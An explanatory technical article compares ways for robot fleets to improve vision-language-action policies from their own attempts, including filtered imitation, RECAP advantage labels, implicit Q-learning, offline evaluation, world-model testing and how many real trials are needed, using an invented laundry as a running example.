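The five tasks were putting two roses and a leaf in a vase, folding a T-shirt, plugging in a charger and then unplugging the phone, screwing a stool together, and packing a phone with its accessories. Two robots that had not been used to collect the training data each attempted every task 60 times without human help, for a total of 120 trials per task. The table shows success rates after each stage of training, with the operators' results for comparison.

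| Task | Robots in final stage | Demonstrations | Corrections | Collective Experience Learning | Human operators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flower arranging | 16 | 35.8% | 98.3% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| T-shirt folding | 16 | 65.0% | 85.8% | 98.3% | 82.5% |
| Phone charging | 16 | 15.8% | 60.0% | 97.5% | 71.7% |
| Stool assembly | 32 | 63.3% | 81.7% | 93.3% | 83.3% |
| Phone packaging | 96 | 1.7% | 79.2% | 98.3% | 75.0% |

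Flower arranging improved by only a single trial, but the other four tasks improved much more. The 95% interval for the final phone packaging result is about 94% to 99.5%. The policies also did better than the average human operator on every task. This is possible because they learned by copying only successful attempts, whereas individual operators' success rates at phone packaging ranged from 25% to 95%.

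Two other methods started from the same corrected policies and continued to use human corrections. RECAP, the value-based method, averaged 85.8% across the tasks, and RLT, which trains a small additional network by reinforcement learning on a single robot, averaged 85.0%. Collective Experience Learning averaged 97.3%, but this doesn't show that it learns more from the same amount of data, because RLT reached 85% at phone packaging after only about 40 attempts and RECAP had only one round of improvement. The advantage of Collective Experience Learning is that it can use thousands of attempts without anyone taking over the controls, though people still had to label every attempt and reset the scenes.

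The method also needs enough robots. Each robot collected data for the same length of time, so more robots meant more attempts. The starting policy succeeded at phone packaging 79% of the time. Retraining lowered this to 51% with four robots and 71% with eight, but raised it to 87% with 16, 93% with 32, 95% with 64 and 98% with 96. Success at phone charging fell from 60% to 40% with two robots but rose to 90% with four.

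*Learning from Fleet Experience* suggests that small fleets may not collect enough varied successes to match their failures. Forgetting could also contribute, because this stage of training leaves out the earlier demonstrations and corrections. The experiments don't separate the effect of more attempts from the effect of more robots. A laundry with 20 robots could pool several days of attempts, but the data would still cover the quirks of only 20 machines.

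### Which parts of the method matter

To find out which parts of the method matter, the researchers changed one setting at a time in the phone-packaging task with 16 robots.

| Change | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 86.7% |
| No failure search, all successes equally likely in training | 64.2% |
| No extra second before and after each match | 57.5% |
| Old weights fade faster (0.80 instead of 0.88) | 70.8% |
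| Old weights fade more slowly (0.95) | 82.5% |
| Robots receive a new policy every 100 training steps instead of 500 | 75.0% |
| Robots receive a new policy every 1,500 training steps | 80.0% |

Without the failure search, the method is ordinary filtered imitation, which left the policy 15 percentage points below its starting level of 79.2%. Copying successes can therefore make a policy worse. The extra seconds around each match mattered even more, probably because a good grasp depends on how the gripper approaches and what it does next.

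Four of the six changes left the policy worse than it was before this stage of training. The laundry shouldn't expect the published settings to work unchanged on towels, because the towel task differs from the phone-box task in its movements and length. The laundry would have to try several settings and keep the old policy if none improved on it.

### Missing actions and false successes

Collective Experience Learning can only copy what some robot has already done. Even if no successful fold contains a recovery from a particular kind of tangle, the search still returns the ten closest stretches. Their weights rise by the same amount whether the match is close or poor, so a new kind of failure can make training focus on irrelevant movements.

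Other methods try to create the missing action. In *CoachSI* (2026), a vision-language model gives a stalled robot its next instruction, and the policy learns from the successful attempts that follow. The success rate in unfamiliar scenes rose from 47.4% to 59.3%, a higher rate than the same amount of human demonstrations or self-collected experience produced.

In *Robot Self-Improvement via Human-Video Dynamics Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also start from failures, but their software proposes several new movements for a failed situation instead of searching only past successes. It predicts the result of each movement and trains the policy on the most promising one. Across seven real tasks, success rose from 40% to 81% without human corrections. This method can produce an action that no robot has tried, but the prediction may be wrong. A gripper's effect on a loose towel is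 probably harder to predict than its effect on a solid object.

A wrong success label also puts bad actions into the store. When Lu and colleagues replaced human labels with a trained success detector, the success rate for inserting the moisturizer container fell from 80% to 60%. They suspect that the detector mistook some recovery attempts for successes. Each rate comes from ten trials, so the difference is only two trials, but the explanation is plausible.

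The failure search could make such errors worse, because it looks for stretches that resemble a failure, and a mislabeled failed attempt may resemble one very closely. Suppose ten of the laundry's 800 stored folds are really failures. They make up about 1% of the store, but if they supply three of the ten matches for a failure, 30% of the added weight goes to repeating a mistake. At 150 failures a day, there would be 1,500 matches, too many to check. An employee could instead review the 50 stretches with the highest weights each evening and delete any that show a bad grasp or a crooked fold.

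## Retraining with a value function

Filtered imitation copies the 54 bad first grasps in the laundry's successful folds and discards every good decision in the 150 failed folds. A value function can separate good decisions from bad ones in both groups because it makes a new prediction at every moment of an attempt.

### Good and bad moments in the same fold

Suppose the value function predicts how many more decisions a fold needs. Time is a cost, so the value is negative, and dividing by 200, the length of an ordinary fold, keeps it roughly between −1 and 0. Halfway through a fold, the prediction is 100 more decisions, a value of −0.50. Ten decisions later it is 80, a value of −0.40. Those ten decisions cost 10/200 = 0.05. Their advantage is the reward (−0.05) plus the new value minus the old one:

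*A* = −0.05 − 0.40 + 0.50 = +0.05

The robot did 20 decisions' worth of work in ten, saving ten decisions, or 0.05 of a fold. If it had dropped a corner instead and the prediction had risen to 110 remaining decisions, the advantage would have been −0.05 − 0.55 + 0.50 = −0.10. Both stretches could belong to the same successful fold, and both would then get the same outcome label.

Amin and colleagues show how the predicted value changes during real attempts. In a successful laundry attempt, it drops when the left arm swings up and crumples the folded shirt, then rises as the robot recovers. In a failed attempt to take a water filter out of a fridge, opening the door scores well and tipping over the filter scores badly.

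Engineers can use such scores to select which examples to keep, to decide how strongly each action counts in training, or to give the policy a tag that describes the action's quality (*What Matters in Quality-Aware VLA Pretraining*, 2026). Amin and colleagues' method, RECAP, uses tags.

### How RECAP trains a policy

RECAP starts with a large policy and a value function, both trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many tasks and robots. Engineers first adapt the policy to one task with ordinary demonstrations. They then repeat four steps:

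1. The robots attempt the task. People label each attempt as a success or failure, and an operator may take over to correct mistakes.
2. The value function trains on all the data collected for the task so far.
3. Software calculates the advantage of each recorded action and labels it positive or negative.
4. The policy trains on all the actions, with the labels as an extra input.

The value function learns from what happened after each moment, recorded as the number of remaining steps or, for a failure, a large penalty. It assigns a probability to each of 201 possible values, and its prediction is their probability-weighted average. In the November 2025 version, the advantage covers the next 50 time steps. The team usually set the threshold so that about 40% of the data from the robots' own attempts counted as positive. For T-shirts and shorts, which the robots already folded reliably but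 slowly, only about 10% did, so that the positive label marked unusually fast work.

The label is plain text, "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative". The policy learns to reproduce bad actions as well as good ones, each with its label, and on the working robot the text always reads "positive". Training leaves the label out 30% of the time, so the network also learns how the robots behave overall. If the policy learns the labelled data exactly, then in any given situation:

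new probability of an action = old probability × (share of that action labelled positive / share of all actions labelled positive)

After a bad grasp, the laundry's robots reopened the gripper 42% of the time. If the software labels 90% of those decisions positive, along with 10% of the decisions to carry on, the policy will reopen the gripper with probability 0.42 × 0.90 / 0.436, or about 87%. Filtered imitation reached only 74% from the same log. It depends more on luck than the advantage does, because some folds succeeded even though the robot carried on, and some failed after a sensible correction.

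The policy can also exaggerate the difference between its labelled and unlabelled behaviour. For example, squaring the ratio in the formula would raise the 87% to 98%. Amin and colleagues exaggerate the difference only moderately, because doing so strongly can make the robot's movements too aggressive.

RECAP makes an exception to the labelling rule for corrections, marking everything an operator does during a takeover as positive, whatever the value function predicts. This lets the policy learn a rescue even if the value function's training data had no successful examples of it, but the policy also learns the operator's mistakes. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that operators don't always act optimally.

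In each round, both networks restart from their general pretrained versions instead of continuing from the previous round. The team found this helped prevent drift, in which small unwanted changes accumulate over several rounds. The networks therefore have to relearn the task from all the stored data each time. A round of training took an average of about 200 hours of computing on one H100 chip, and individual runs took between 20 and 520 hours. The robot doesn't need the value function while working, so the method doesn't slow it down.

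### What RECAP improved

The team tested RECAP on two-armed robots that made espresso, assembled boxes and folded laundry. They measured the success rate and throughput, the number of successful attempts per hour. After the policy learned from its own attempts, its throughput on the two hardest tasks, espresso and varied laundry, more than doubled, and its failures fell by about half. The success rate exceeded 90% on every task except varied laundry.

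Two rounds of 300 attempts on four robots raised throughput with T-shirts and shorts by 50%, without any human corrections. The first round raised success above 90%, and the second mainly made the robots faster. In box assembly, throughput fell after the first round and then doubled in the second, so one round may be too few to judge the method.

In another experiment, the researchers tried to remove one fault. The robot had to fold a T-shirt with the collar centred and facing up, starting from an arrangement in which the earlier policy often failed. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, it succeeded 97% of the time. Amin and colleagues present this as learning from the robot's own attempts alone. But the appendix to an earlier version of their paper lists about 1,000 autonomous attempts and 658 with corrections for the same experiment, so it is unclear whether the robot could have learned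 this without corrections.

The team also compared RECAP with two other ways to use the same data. Advantage-weighted regression (AWR) copies every action but gives more weight to those with higher advantages. With a typical exponential weighting, the stretch that scored +0.05 might count 20 times as much as the one that scored −0.10. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) makes good actions more likely and bad ones less likely, while limiting how far the policy can change.

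On T-shirts and shorts, neither method improved much on the starting policy. AWR succeeded reasonably often but worked slowly, and PPO was stable only with a very tight limit on how much the policy could change. PPO was at a disadvantage because it normally collects new attempts after every few updates, which is impractical on real robots.

RECAP's advantage over AWR may not hold elsewhere. In *ALOE* (Yang, Wang et al., 2026), robots placing phone accessories in their packaging succeeded 80% of the time with AWR and 70% with RECAP. With 60 trials per method, that is a difference of six successes, which could be chance. *ALOE*'s version of RECAP also started from a model that had not learned the labels during pretraining.

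*VLA-Precision* (2026) reports that RECAP needs an average of over 1,000 attempts per task on real robots, while some methods for smaller policies need only an hour or two of practice. Amin and colleagues report using from 600 attempts for T-shirts and shorts to about 1,900 for boxes. The invented laundry makes 1,000 attempts in a day, but a single home robot that folds ten towels a day would take more than three months to make that many.

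### When the labels fail to help

Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out in *ALIGN* that a small prediction error can flip a positive or negative label, because the usual method predicts two values, subtracts one from the other and applies a threshold. If the laundry's threshold is +0.04, an error of 0.02 in one prediction can turn the stretch that scored +0.05 into a negative example.

In recordings of a robot stacking bowls, labels calculated in the style of RECAP missed 29% of the moments that people had marked as good, although 98% of the positive labels were right. A network trained to choose the label directly from two images missed 21%.

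The label may also have little effect on the policy, because the text has to pass through the language part of the network before it reaches the part that generates movement. Wang, Qiu and colleagues therefore feed the label into every layer of the movement generator. With both changes, the robot stacked the bowls in 27 of 30 trials and hung up a key in 17 of 30. With the best earlier method, it stacked the bowls 17 times and hung up the key 10 times.

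The network learned its labels from clean demonstrations, where a later image nearly always shows more progress. The labels therefore measure progress, which isn't quite the same as the quality of an action.

In *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data*, Kripner and Straka (2026) trained a simulated arm to move a chess king between named squares, then added the arm's own attempts to the training data. One experiment combined 1,000 demonstrations with 1,000 attempts by a policy that succeeded 32% of the time. Another used 10,000 of each and a policy that succeeded 60% of the time. In both experiments, neither filtered imitation nor RECAP-style labels clearly beat training for equally long on the demonstrations alone. Each model was tested in 1,000 trials, so an improvement of more than a few percentage points would have shown up.

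The policy used the labels. In one test it succeeded 30% of the time with a positive label and 24% with a negative one, but it didn't become better than a policy without labels. A large value function also memorized its training attempts. If a network recognizes a failed attempt from training, it can predict failure from the first image. Nothing the robot does later changes the prediction, so the advantages contain almost no information about individual actions. Kripner and Straka switched to a smaller network, trained it with only one pass through the data, and checked its predictions on attempts left out of training.

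They left out RECAP's pretraining with labels and its human corrections, and they studied one task with one training run per setting. Corrections from an automatic coach gave no consistent improvement either. The result suggests that adding a label to an existing policy is not enough, but it doesn't refute Amin and colleagues. The laundry should keep at least 100 folds out of the value function's training data to check for memorization.

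### Implicit Q-learning

After a bad grasp, RECAP's value function would predict a 45% chance of success, the rate in the log, even though a robot that always reopened the gripper would succeed 80% of the time. Training could instead look for the highest-scoring action, but that would favour the flick, whose score may be far too high because it has never been tried.

Implicit Q-learning, which Kostrikov, Nair and Levine introduced in 2021, favours good actions without scoring any that are missing from the log. It uses two networks, a critic and a value network. The critic predicts the future reward *Q*(*o*, *a*) after taking action *a* in situation *o*. The value network predicts the value *V*(*o*) of the situation and learns from the critic's scores for logged actions. The central idea, as Wang and colleagues describe it in work that builds on this method, is to penalize the value network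 more for predicting too little than for predicting too much.

Suppose logged actions that score above the prediction get a weight of 0.9 and those below it a weight of 0.1. In the laundry's log, 50 robots reopened the gripper, which scores 0.80, and 70 carried on, which scores 0.20. The prediction settles where the weighted errors balance:

0.9 × 50 × (0.80 − *V*) = 0.1 × 70 × (*V* − 0.20)

This gives *V* = 0.72, whereas equal weights would give the average, 0.45. The higher figure is much closer to what a good policy could achieve, and the calculation never involves the flick.

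The critic then learns from the value network. Its target for an action is the immediate reward plus the value of the situation that follows:

target for *Q*(*oₜ*, *aₜ*) = *rₜ* + *V*(*oₜ₊₁*)

This link lets training combine a good start by one robot with a good finish by another, even if no robot did both in the same fold. RECAP's value function can't do this because it learns only from how each attempt actually ended. Amin and colleagues accept this limitation because they found their approach simple and highly reliable.

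Giving more weight to high scores also makes the value network more sensitive to a critic that scores a logged action too high. Pessimistic methods guard against such errors, commonly by training several critics and using the lowest score for each action. Suppose four critics score the flick at 0.90, 0.70, 0.55 and 0.30, and reopening at 0.82, 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78. The lowest scores are 0.30 and 0.78, so the flick ranks below reopening. Critics' scores tend to vary more for actions with little data, so using the lowest score penalizes those actions.

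Yang and colleagues tested this by having a robot sort objects it had not seen in training. It succeeded 75% of the time when training used the lowest estimate from four critics, 70% with the lowest from two, and 60% with a single critic. Averaging two critics' estimates gave 45%. There is no obvious reason for an average of two to do so much worse than one, so some of these differences are probably due to random variation between training runs.

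### Learning While Deploying

Wang and colleagues adapted implicit Q-learning to a fleet whose robots work on different tasks and share one policy. Their value network predicts the distribution of the critic's scores for logged actions. Training uses a quantile of that distribution, which is the score that a given share of the actions don't exceed.

After the bad grasp, 58% of the logged actions score 0.20 and 42% score 0.80, so a quantile below 0.58 gives 0.20 and a quantile above it gives 0.80. When the system trains on stored data, it starts from a quantile of 0.6 and subtracts up to 0.3, depending on how spread out the scores are. Here it would subtract about 0.04, and the resulting quantile of 0.56 gives the cautious value, 0.20. While the robots are practising, the system starts from 0.9, which gives 0.80. This optimism is less risky during practice because the robots soon find out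 whether a promising action works. Real distributions rarely have just two scores, so the value usually changes less abruptly as the quantile changes.

The policy learns from the critic's gradient, which shows how a small change to a movement would change the predicted reward. In the laundry, the gradient might show that the grasp would score higher if the gripper closed one centimetre nearer the corner. The policy can then learn a slightly better movement than any in the log, whereas RECAP and AWR reweight recorded ones. But the gradient may point towards a movement that the critic overrates, so training limits how far the new policy can move from a frozen copy of the original.

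Sending the gradient back through all the steps that turn random numbers into a movement is slow and unstable, so Wang and colleagues use Q-learning with Adjoint Matching. This method converts the gradient at the finished movement into a separate training target for each step.

When a long task such as a fold is rewarded only at the end, a critic that looks one decision ahead has to be trained through 200 predictions to carry the signal back to the start. So for long tasks in the stored data, the system looks ten chunks of movement ahead. During practice it looks only one chunk ahead, because a longer stretch would more often run from the robot's own movement into a person's correction. Corrections receive rewards like any other data, so a clumsy correction doesn't automatically count as good.

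The first stage of training used 652 hours of stored data. About half came from demonstrations, and the rest from earlier policies and from people who deliberately explored ways to fail. Then 16 two-armed robots practised eight tasks for four hours, producing about 60 robot-hours of new data. Four tasks involved restocking and tidying a shop. The other four were longer, such as making tea, and typically took three to five minutes. The table gives the scores for these long tasks.

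| Training | Tea | Juice | Cocktail | Shoes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations alone | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| HG-DAgger | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| RECAP | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Learning While Deploying, stored data only | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| Learning While Deploying, with practice | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.91 |

The robots also completed or gave up on the long tasks about 24 seconds sooner on average than with demonstrations alone. On the shop tasks, every method except demonstrations alone scored about 0.95 or higher, so those tasks can't show which method is best.

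Trained evaluators scored each part of a long task, giving 1 point for success, half a point for success with a minor imperfection or a single retry, and nothing for failure. These scores are not success rates, since a robot that does five of six steps perfectly and then spills the tea scores 0.83. The evaluators followed a fixed rubric, but they still had to decide what counted as minor.

The comparison with RECAP and HG-DAgger also has weaknesses. Wang and colleagues built their own versions of both. Their RECAP used one advantage threshold for all eight tasks, whereas Amin and colleagues set a threshold and trained a separate policy for each task. Wang and colleagues' version learned from the demonstrations and two rounds of about 60 robot-hours each, so it had more new experience than Learning While Deploying. But it didn't have the 316 hours of stored failures and other non-demonstration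 data. The difference between 0.91 and 0.77 therefore reflects the data and the implementation as well as the method.

Wang and colleagues got cleaner evidence by changing only one component of their system. When they replaced the distribution with the single number used in ordinary implicit Q-learning, the average score on long tasks after practice fell from 0.91 to 0.78. They suggest that a single number blurs rare successes that the robots could learn to repeat. The result supports their design, but a value-based method without the distribution still did about as well as their version of RECAP.

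### How mixed logs mislead a value function

Human help can make a bad situation look safer than it is. Suppose operators at the laundry take over after half of the bad grasps and rescue 95% of those folds, while the robots complete 25% of the rest without help. In the log, a bad grasp then appears to lower the chance of success from 88% to 60%, although the chance falls to 25% for a robot working alone. As a result, training discourages the mistake too weakly.

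The opposite error occurs when the policy improves. If the latest version has learned to recover from most bad grasps, a value function trained on older attempts will still predict failure after a bad grasp, and training may discourage useful recoveries. Yang and colleagues attribute both errors to evaluating the mixture of behavior in the log. A single attempt may combine actions from an old version, a person and the current version, so the mixture may not correspond to any policy a robot could run.

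Their method evaluates the current policy instead. For each logged action, the policy generates the movement it would make next, and the critic's score for it becomes part of the training target. Because the log may contain few similar movements, the method uses several critics and takes the lowest score. It then trains the policy to copy logged actions, giving more weight to those that score better than the policy's usual behaviour.

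On new attempts by the current policy, the critic's scores had a correlation of 0.96 with the rewards the robot received, compared with 0.76 for a value function trained on the mixture. Their rank correlations were much closer, at 0.93 and 0.91, so the simpler value function mostly ranked moments correctly but got the sizes of the differences wrong. Those sizes matter when training compares an advantage with a threshold or uses it as a weight.

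Even a log made by a single policy can be misleading, because one image doesn't always show how far a task has progressed. A large towel folded once can look like a smaller towel that the robot hasn't started on. Xia, Ren and colleagues compared value functions given only the current images with ones also given the previous five or 30 frames. They then used each value function to train policies for inserting a chip and taking blocks apart.

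| Images available to the value function | Later stages scored higher | Response to errors | Chip success | Block success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current only | 95.2% | 35.2 | 28% | 44% |
| Current and 5 earlier frames | 95.6% | 41.1 | 46% | 60% |
| Current and 30 earlier frames | 95.1% | 35.8 | 30% | 42% |

All three value functions were about equally good at giving higher values to later stages of a task. The best one stood out more for how far its prediction fell when the robot made a mistake. Predictions that rise steadily during successful folds are therefore weak evidence that a value function works. Three value functions are too few to show a general rule. However, the laundry could easily run the same check by having employees mark the start of each mistake in a few dozen clips.

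The best way to turn values into labels also depended on the task. The strict rule looked 20 frames ahead and kept the best 30% of the data, while a looser one looked 60 frames ahead and kept the best half. After one round of practice, the strict rule gave 56% success at inserting the chip, against 32% for the looser one. The looser rule did better at taking the blocks apart, with 84% success against 70%. Inserting a chip depends on short, precise movements, whereas a useful move in taking blocks apart may show its benefit only after a few seconds. Towel folding needs both precise grasps and longer movements, so the laundry would have to test more than one setting.

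Training is also at risk when the robot starts to practise, because it reaches situations that the value function hasn't seen. *FORCE* (2026) first adapts the value function to the new attempts and only then makes large changes to the policy. On six real tasks, its average success rate was 98.3%, compared with 45.0% for copying demonstrations. The paper credits this warm-up with preventing the policy from collapsing soon after practice starts, but the warm-up can't account for the whole gain, since the method also filters the actions it learns from.

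None of these remedies corrects a wrong outcome label, and detailed scores can make an error such as the hidden rumples look precise.

### Choosing between values and selected actions

Comparisons between value-based methods and imitation of selected actions point in different directions, partly because the researchers gave the methods different data.

| Study and task | Imitation | Value-based method | Main difference in conditions |
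|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, packing a phone | 43% | 80% | Imitation used only successful data |
| Yang and colleagues, sorting products | 82% | 87% | Same as above |
| Xia and colleagues, inserting a chip | 20% | 56% | Imitation copied every correction, including failed tries |
| Wang and colleagues, four long tasks | 0.73 | 0.91 | Value-based method also had 316 hours of other stored data |
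| Kripner and Straka, chess in simulation | No clear gain | No clear gain | No human corrections or pretraining with labels |
| Learning from Fleet Experience, five tasks | 97.3% | 85.8% | Imitation had many more attempts; RECAP had one round |

The phone-packing result looks like the strongest evidence for value functions, because both methods started from the same model and used similar rounds of practice with human help. But the imitation policy had reached 55% one round earlier, so the size of the gap depends on which round is used for the comparison. The difference in the sorting task could be due to chance.

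The last row shows that imitation can perform best when there are enough successful attempts. Collective Experience Learning uses failures to choose which successes to copy, so a value function is probably not the only way to learn from a failed attempt. Wang and colleagues are more convincing when they argue that imitation struggles to use partial progress, retries and recoveries, because good and bad actions follow one another closely in such attempts.

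The two approaches can also work together. In *Self-Improving Vision-Language-Action Models with Data Generation via Residual RL*, Xiao, Lin and colleagues (2026) use reinforcement learning to train small specialist networks that take over where the main policy fails. The main policy then learns by imitating the attempts these specialists produce. The large network therefore avoids reinforcement learning, which is less stable than imitation, although the specialists still need practice and a reliable reward. The main policy reached 99% success on the simulated LIBERO tasks.

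A value function seems most useful when tasks are long, speed matters, or successful attempts contain a lot of clumsy work. But it requires training another network and choosing a threshold, and its errors are hard to see. Imitation is easier to check because an employee can watch the actions that the policy will copy.

The laundry has 850 successful folds a day, so it can reasonably start with imitation while also training a value function. If the predicted value falls at the moments employees mark as mistakes, engineers could first use it to remove the 54 bad grasps from the successful folds while keeping the recoveries that followed. They could move on to training with labels once imitation stops improving the robots, or once slow folds become a bigger problem than crooked ones.

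## Testing an updated policy and releasing it

An overnight training run can produce a policy that fits the data better but folds worse. Loading it onto all 20 of the laundry's robots would expose the problem, but could leave a day's towels badly folded. Engineers can catch some bad versions earlier by using the log or a simulator. Neither is accurate enough to choose between policies that perform similarly, so the final decision needs trials on real robots.

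### Estimating success from the log

The simplest check measures how far the new policy's movements differ from the recorded ones. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, cites a comparison of six policy versions for a Google robot in which smaller differences correlated only weakly with real success (0.31). Results from a simulator built to look like the real scene correlated much more strongly (0.92). The researchers measured the differences on only 25 demonstrations, all from the training data, so a fairer check might have predicted success better. But a policy can match a recorded fold almost everywhere and still miss the corner by four centimetres.

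Importance weighting uses the recorded outcomes as well. It counts each logged attempt more heavily if the new policy would have been likelier to act that way:

estimated success = average over logged attempts of [outcome × product over all decisions of π_new(*a*|*o*) / π_old(*a*|*o*)]

Suppose the new version would reopen the gripper after 75% of bad first grasps. In the log, the old version reopened it after 50 of 120 bad first grasps, which led to 40 good folds, and carried on after the other 70, which led to 14 good folds. The new version is 1.8 times as likely to reopen the gripper, so each of the 40 good folds counts as 1.8. It is 0.43 times as likely to carry on, so each of the 14 counts as 0.43. The weighted total is 72 + 6 = 78 good folds out of 120. This gives an estimated success rate of 65% after a bad first grasp, compared with 45% in the log, without running the new version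 on a robot.

This works for one decision, but a fold has about 200, and their ratios multiply. If the new version is 5% likelier than the old one to take every recorded action, the fold gets a weight of 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000. If it is 5% less likely each time, the weight is about 0.00004. These are extreme cases, because ratios above and below 1 partly cancel. But even if each ratio is equally likely to be 1.2 or 0.8, a typical fold has a weight of about 0.02, although the average weight should be 1. A few folds with enormous weights determine the estimate, so another day's log could produce a very different one.

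Deng, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *RoboFQE*, add that robot logs rarely contain the action probabilities that weighting needs. They use fitted Q-evaluation instead, which trains a value function for the new policy on old attempts:

1. At the last decision of an attempt, the network learns to predict the outcome label, 1 or 0.
2. At every earlier decision, the software gives the new policy the next recorded image and notes which action it would choose. The network's current prediction for that action becomes the training target for the decision before it.
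3. After training, engineers average the predictions for the new policy's first actions over the recorded starting images.

The method doesn't search for the highest-scoring action, so it avoids one cause of inflated predictions. But its predictions are still guesses whenever the new policy chooses a movement that is missing from the log.

Deng and colleagues tested the method on a real arm that stacked blocks. They estimated the success rates of three policies from a log of 150 demonstrations and 100 attempts by a different policy. The three policies succeeded in 33%, 58.5% and 81% of real attempts. The estimates were off by an average of 7.5% of the true rate, with a correlation of 0.90, even though the automatic success detector that labelled the log was right only 83% of the time. At the laundry, an error of 7.5% would be about six percentage points. Engineers could use such an estimate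 to detect a version that folds half as well as the old one, but not to distinguish a success rate of 85% from one of 90%.

The errors are larger when the log contains few relevant attempts. In a simulated test with five tasks in a row, the method estimated a 95% chance of completing the first task, close to the true figure of 96%. It underestimated the chance of completing all five, at 54% instead of 76%, because the log contained few attempts at the later tasks that started from the situations the earlier ones leave behind. *Offline Policy Evaluation for Manipulation Policies via Discounted Liveness Formulation* (2026) describes two more difficulties, both common in towel folding. Some attempts end only because time runs out, and robots that recover from mistakes don't make steady progress.

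These calculations can use employees' ratings instead of success. If every logged fold ends with a neatness grade from 0 to 5, the value function predicts the average grade the new version would receive. This works only if employees' standards stay the same, and the predicted grade won't reflect faults the graders couldn't see. Deng and colleagues tested predictions of success, not ratings, so the laundry would need to compare predicted and actual grades for several versions before relying on the predictions.

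*Physical AI* concludes that estimates from logs can help a team choose between policies but can't validate behaviour that the log doesn't cover. For example, if the new version has learned to flick towels open from the middle and the log contains no such attempts, engineers need to run the policy and watch it do this.

### Simulators and generated video

In a simulator, the policy has to deal with the results of its own actions, so small mistakes can build up as they do on a real robot. Wang and colleagues, who used machine judges to rank policies in *R2S-Eval*, built a simulator that matched the real objects and their robot's shape, joints and cameras. To test the match, they replayed the movements from 3,525 real demonstrations in the simulator, and 97.8% succeeded. When a replay failed, the software moved the objects slightly and tried again.

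For each of six policies, the average success rate across seven tasks in simulation was within five percentage points of the real one. The largest gap was between 58.1% in simulation and 53.6% in reality. But the researchers had first adapted each policy with simulated data, so the network tested in simulation wasn't the one on the real robot. Such a test is acceptable for choosing between types of model, but less so for approving the exact network a laundry is about to install. Cloth would also be much harder to simulate than the rigid objects in these tasks.

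With a learned video model, often called a world model, developers can test a policy without building a simulator. The policy receives an image and chooses an action, the video model generates the next image, and the cycle repeats. A person or a vision-language model then judges the finished video. In *RoboWorld*, Jeon, Ye and colleagues (2026) generated 4,186 such videos for eight policies. The scores had a correlation of 0.989 with the policies' standing in RoboArena, a large programme of real trials, and the test took about 100 hours on an H100 chip. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.983 for six policies, but its model received each policy's recorded actions, so the policies never had to react to the generated images. *PlayWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.877.

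These figures overstate how well the models would do at the laundry's task of comparing two similar versions. *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) used a video model to predict the order of seven policies from RoboArena. Six had average progress scores between 35% and 46%, and the seventh scored 5%. A model that can only recognise a very bad policy will still get a high correlation across such a group. Among the six similar policies, the correlation was 0.05. *RoboWorld* used a different video model, so this doesn't refute its result, but it is a reason not to treat a high correlation as proof that a model can rank similar policies.

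Video models also predict success rates inaccurately, sometimes too low and sometimes too high. Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) checked predictions for eight policy versions against more than 1,600 real trials. The predictions ranked the versions accurately but underestimated their success rates. In *PrimeSim* (2026), a comparison model underestimated the success rates of the three strongest of eight policies by 12 to 18 percentage points, while the paper's own model stayed within seven points for all eight. The true rates in that test came from a conventional simulator. *DreamTrue* (2026) found the opposite error, in which video models showed failed grasps as completed tasks.

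A model can also correctly predict that a policy will fail but get the reason wrong. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven video models against a simulator with two-armed robots. The models were off by 16 to 34 percentage points on average when they predicted how often a policy would choose the wrong target or bungle the right movement. They were almost useless for comparing where in a task different policies fail.

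The video models also missed the conditions under which a policy stops working. Zhang and colleagues chose pairs of scenes where a small change, such as turning an object, sharply altered the success rate. The models understated the difference in 95% of comparisons. In one case, turning a bottle by 20 degrees cut the success rate from 100% to 0%. Two models predicted a fall of 20 percentage points, one predicted no change, and the other four predicted an improvement. A laundry that used such a model to check whether thicker towels would cause trouble would probably get an overly reassuring answer.

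Generated video seems more useful for finding hazards that nobody should stage with a real robot first. In one generated video from the Veo tests, the policy touched a person's hand while reaching for a red block. In another, it closed a laptop with scissors lying on it. The team then reproduced both behaviours on a real robot with props. A video without hazards is much weaker evidence that a policy is safe, because the video model handled contact with small objects poorly and sometimes made objects appear from nowhere. The videos also lasted only eight seconds, too short to show a whole fold, which takes about 100 seconds.

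### How many real trials are enough

The number of trials depends mostly on the size of the difference. If the old and new versions have success rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, each needs about:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The 1.96 sets a 5% chance of declaring a difference when the two versions are equally good. The 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the chosen size. For success rates of 85% and 90%, the result is 7.84 × 0.2175 / 0.0025, or about 680 attempts per version.

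| Old version | New version | Attempts per version | Time for the laundry's fleet to test both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 95% | 140 | 0.3 days |
| 85% | 90% | 680 | 1.4 days |
| 85% | 87% | 4,700 | 9.4 days |
| 98% | 99% | 2,300 | 4.6 days |

Halving the difference between two policies' success rates roughly quadruples the number of trials needed to detect it. At 30 seconds a clip, a person needs more than 11 hours to label the trials for a comparison between success rates of 85% and 90%.

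Small trials leave a policy's true success rate uncertain, even when the result is excellent. The phone-packaging policy succeeded in 118 of 120 trials, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 94% to 99.5%. For a fleet that makes 1,000 attempts a day, that range corresponds to between five and nearly 60 daily failures.

The formula assumes that staff choose the number of trials in advance and look at the result once. If they check it five times at equal intervals and stop as soon as the difference looks significant, the chance of a false alarm rises from 5% to about 14%. Badithela and colleagues use tests that remain valid however often people check. In a simple test of this kind, the old and new versions each fold one of a pair of similar towels, and staff keep a running score that starts at 1. After each pair, they multiply the score by 1.2 if only the new version succeeded, multiply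 it by 0.8 if only the old version succeeded, and otherwise leave it unchanged.

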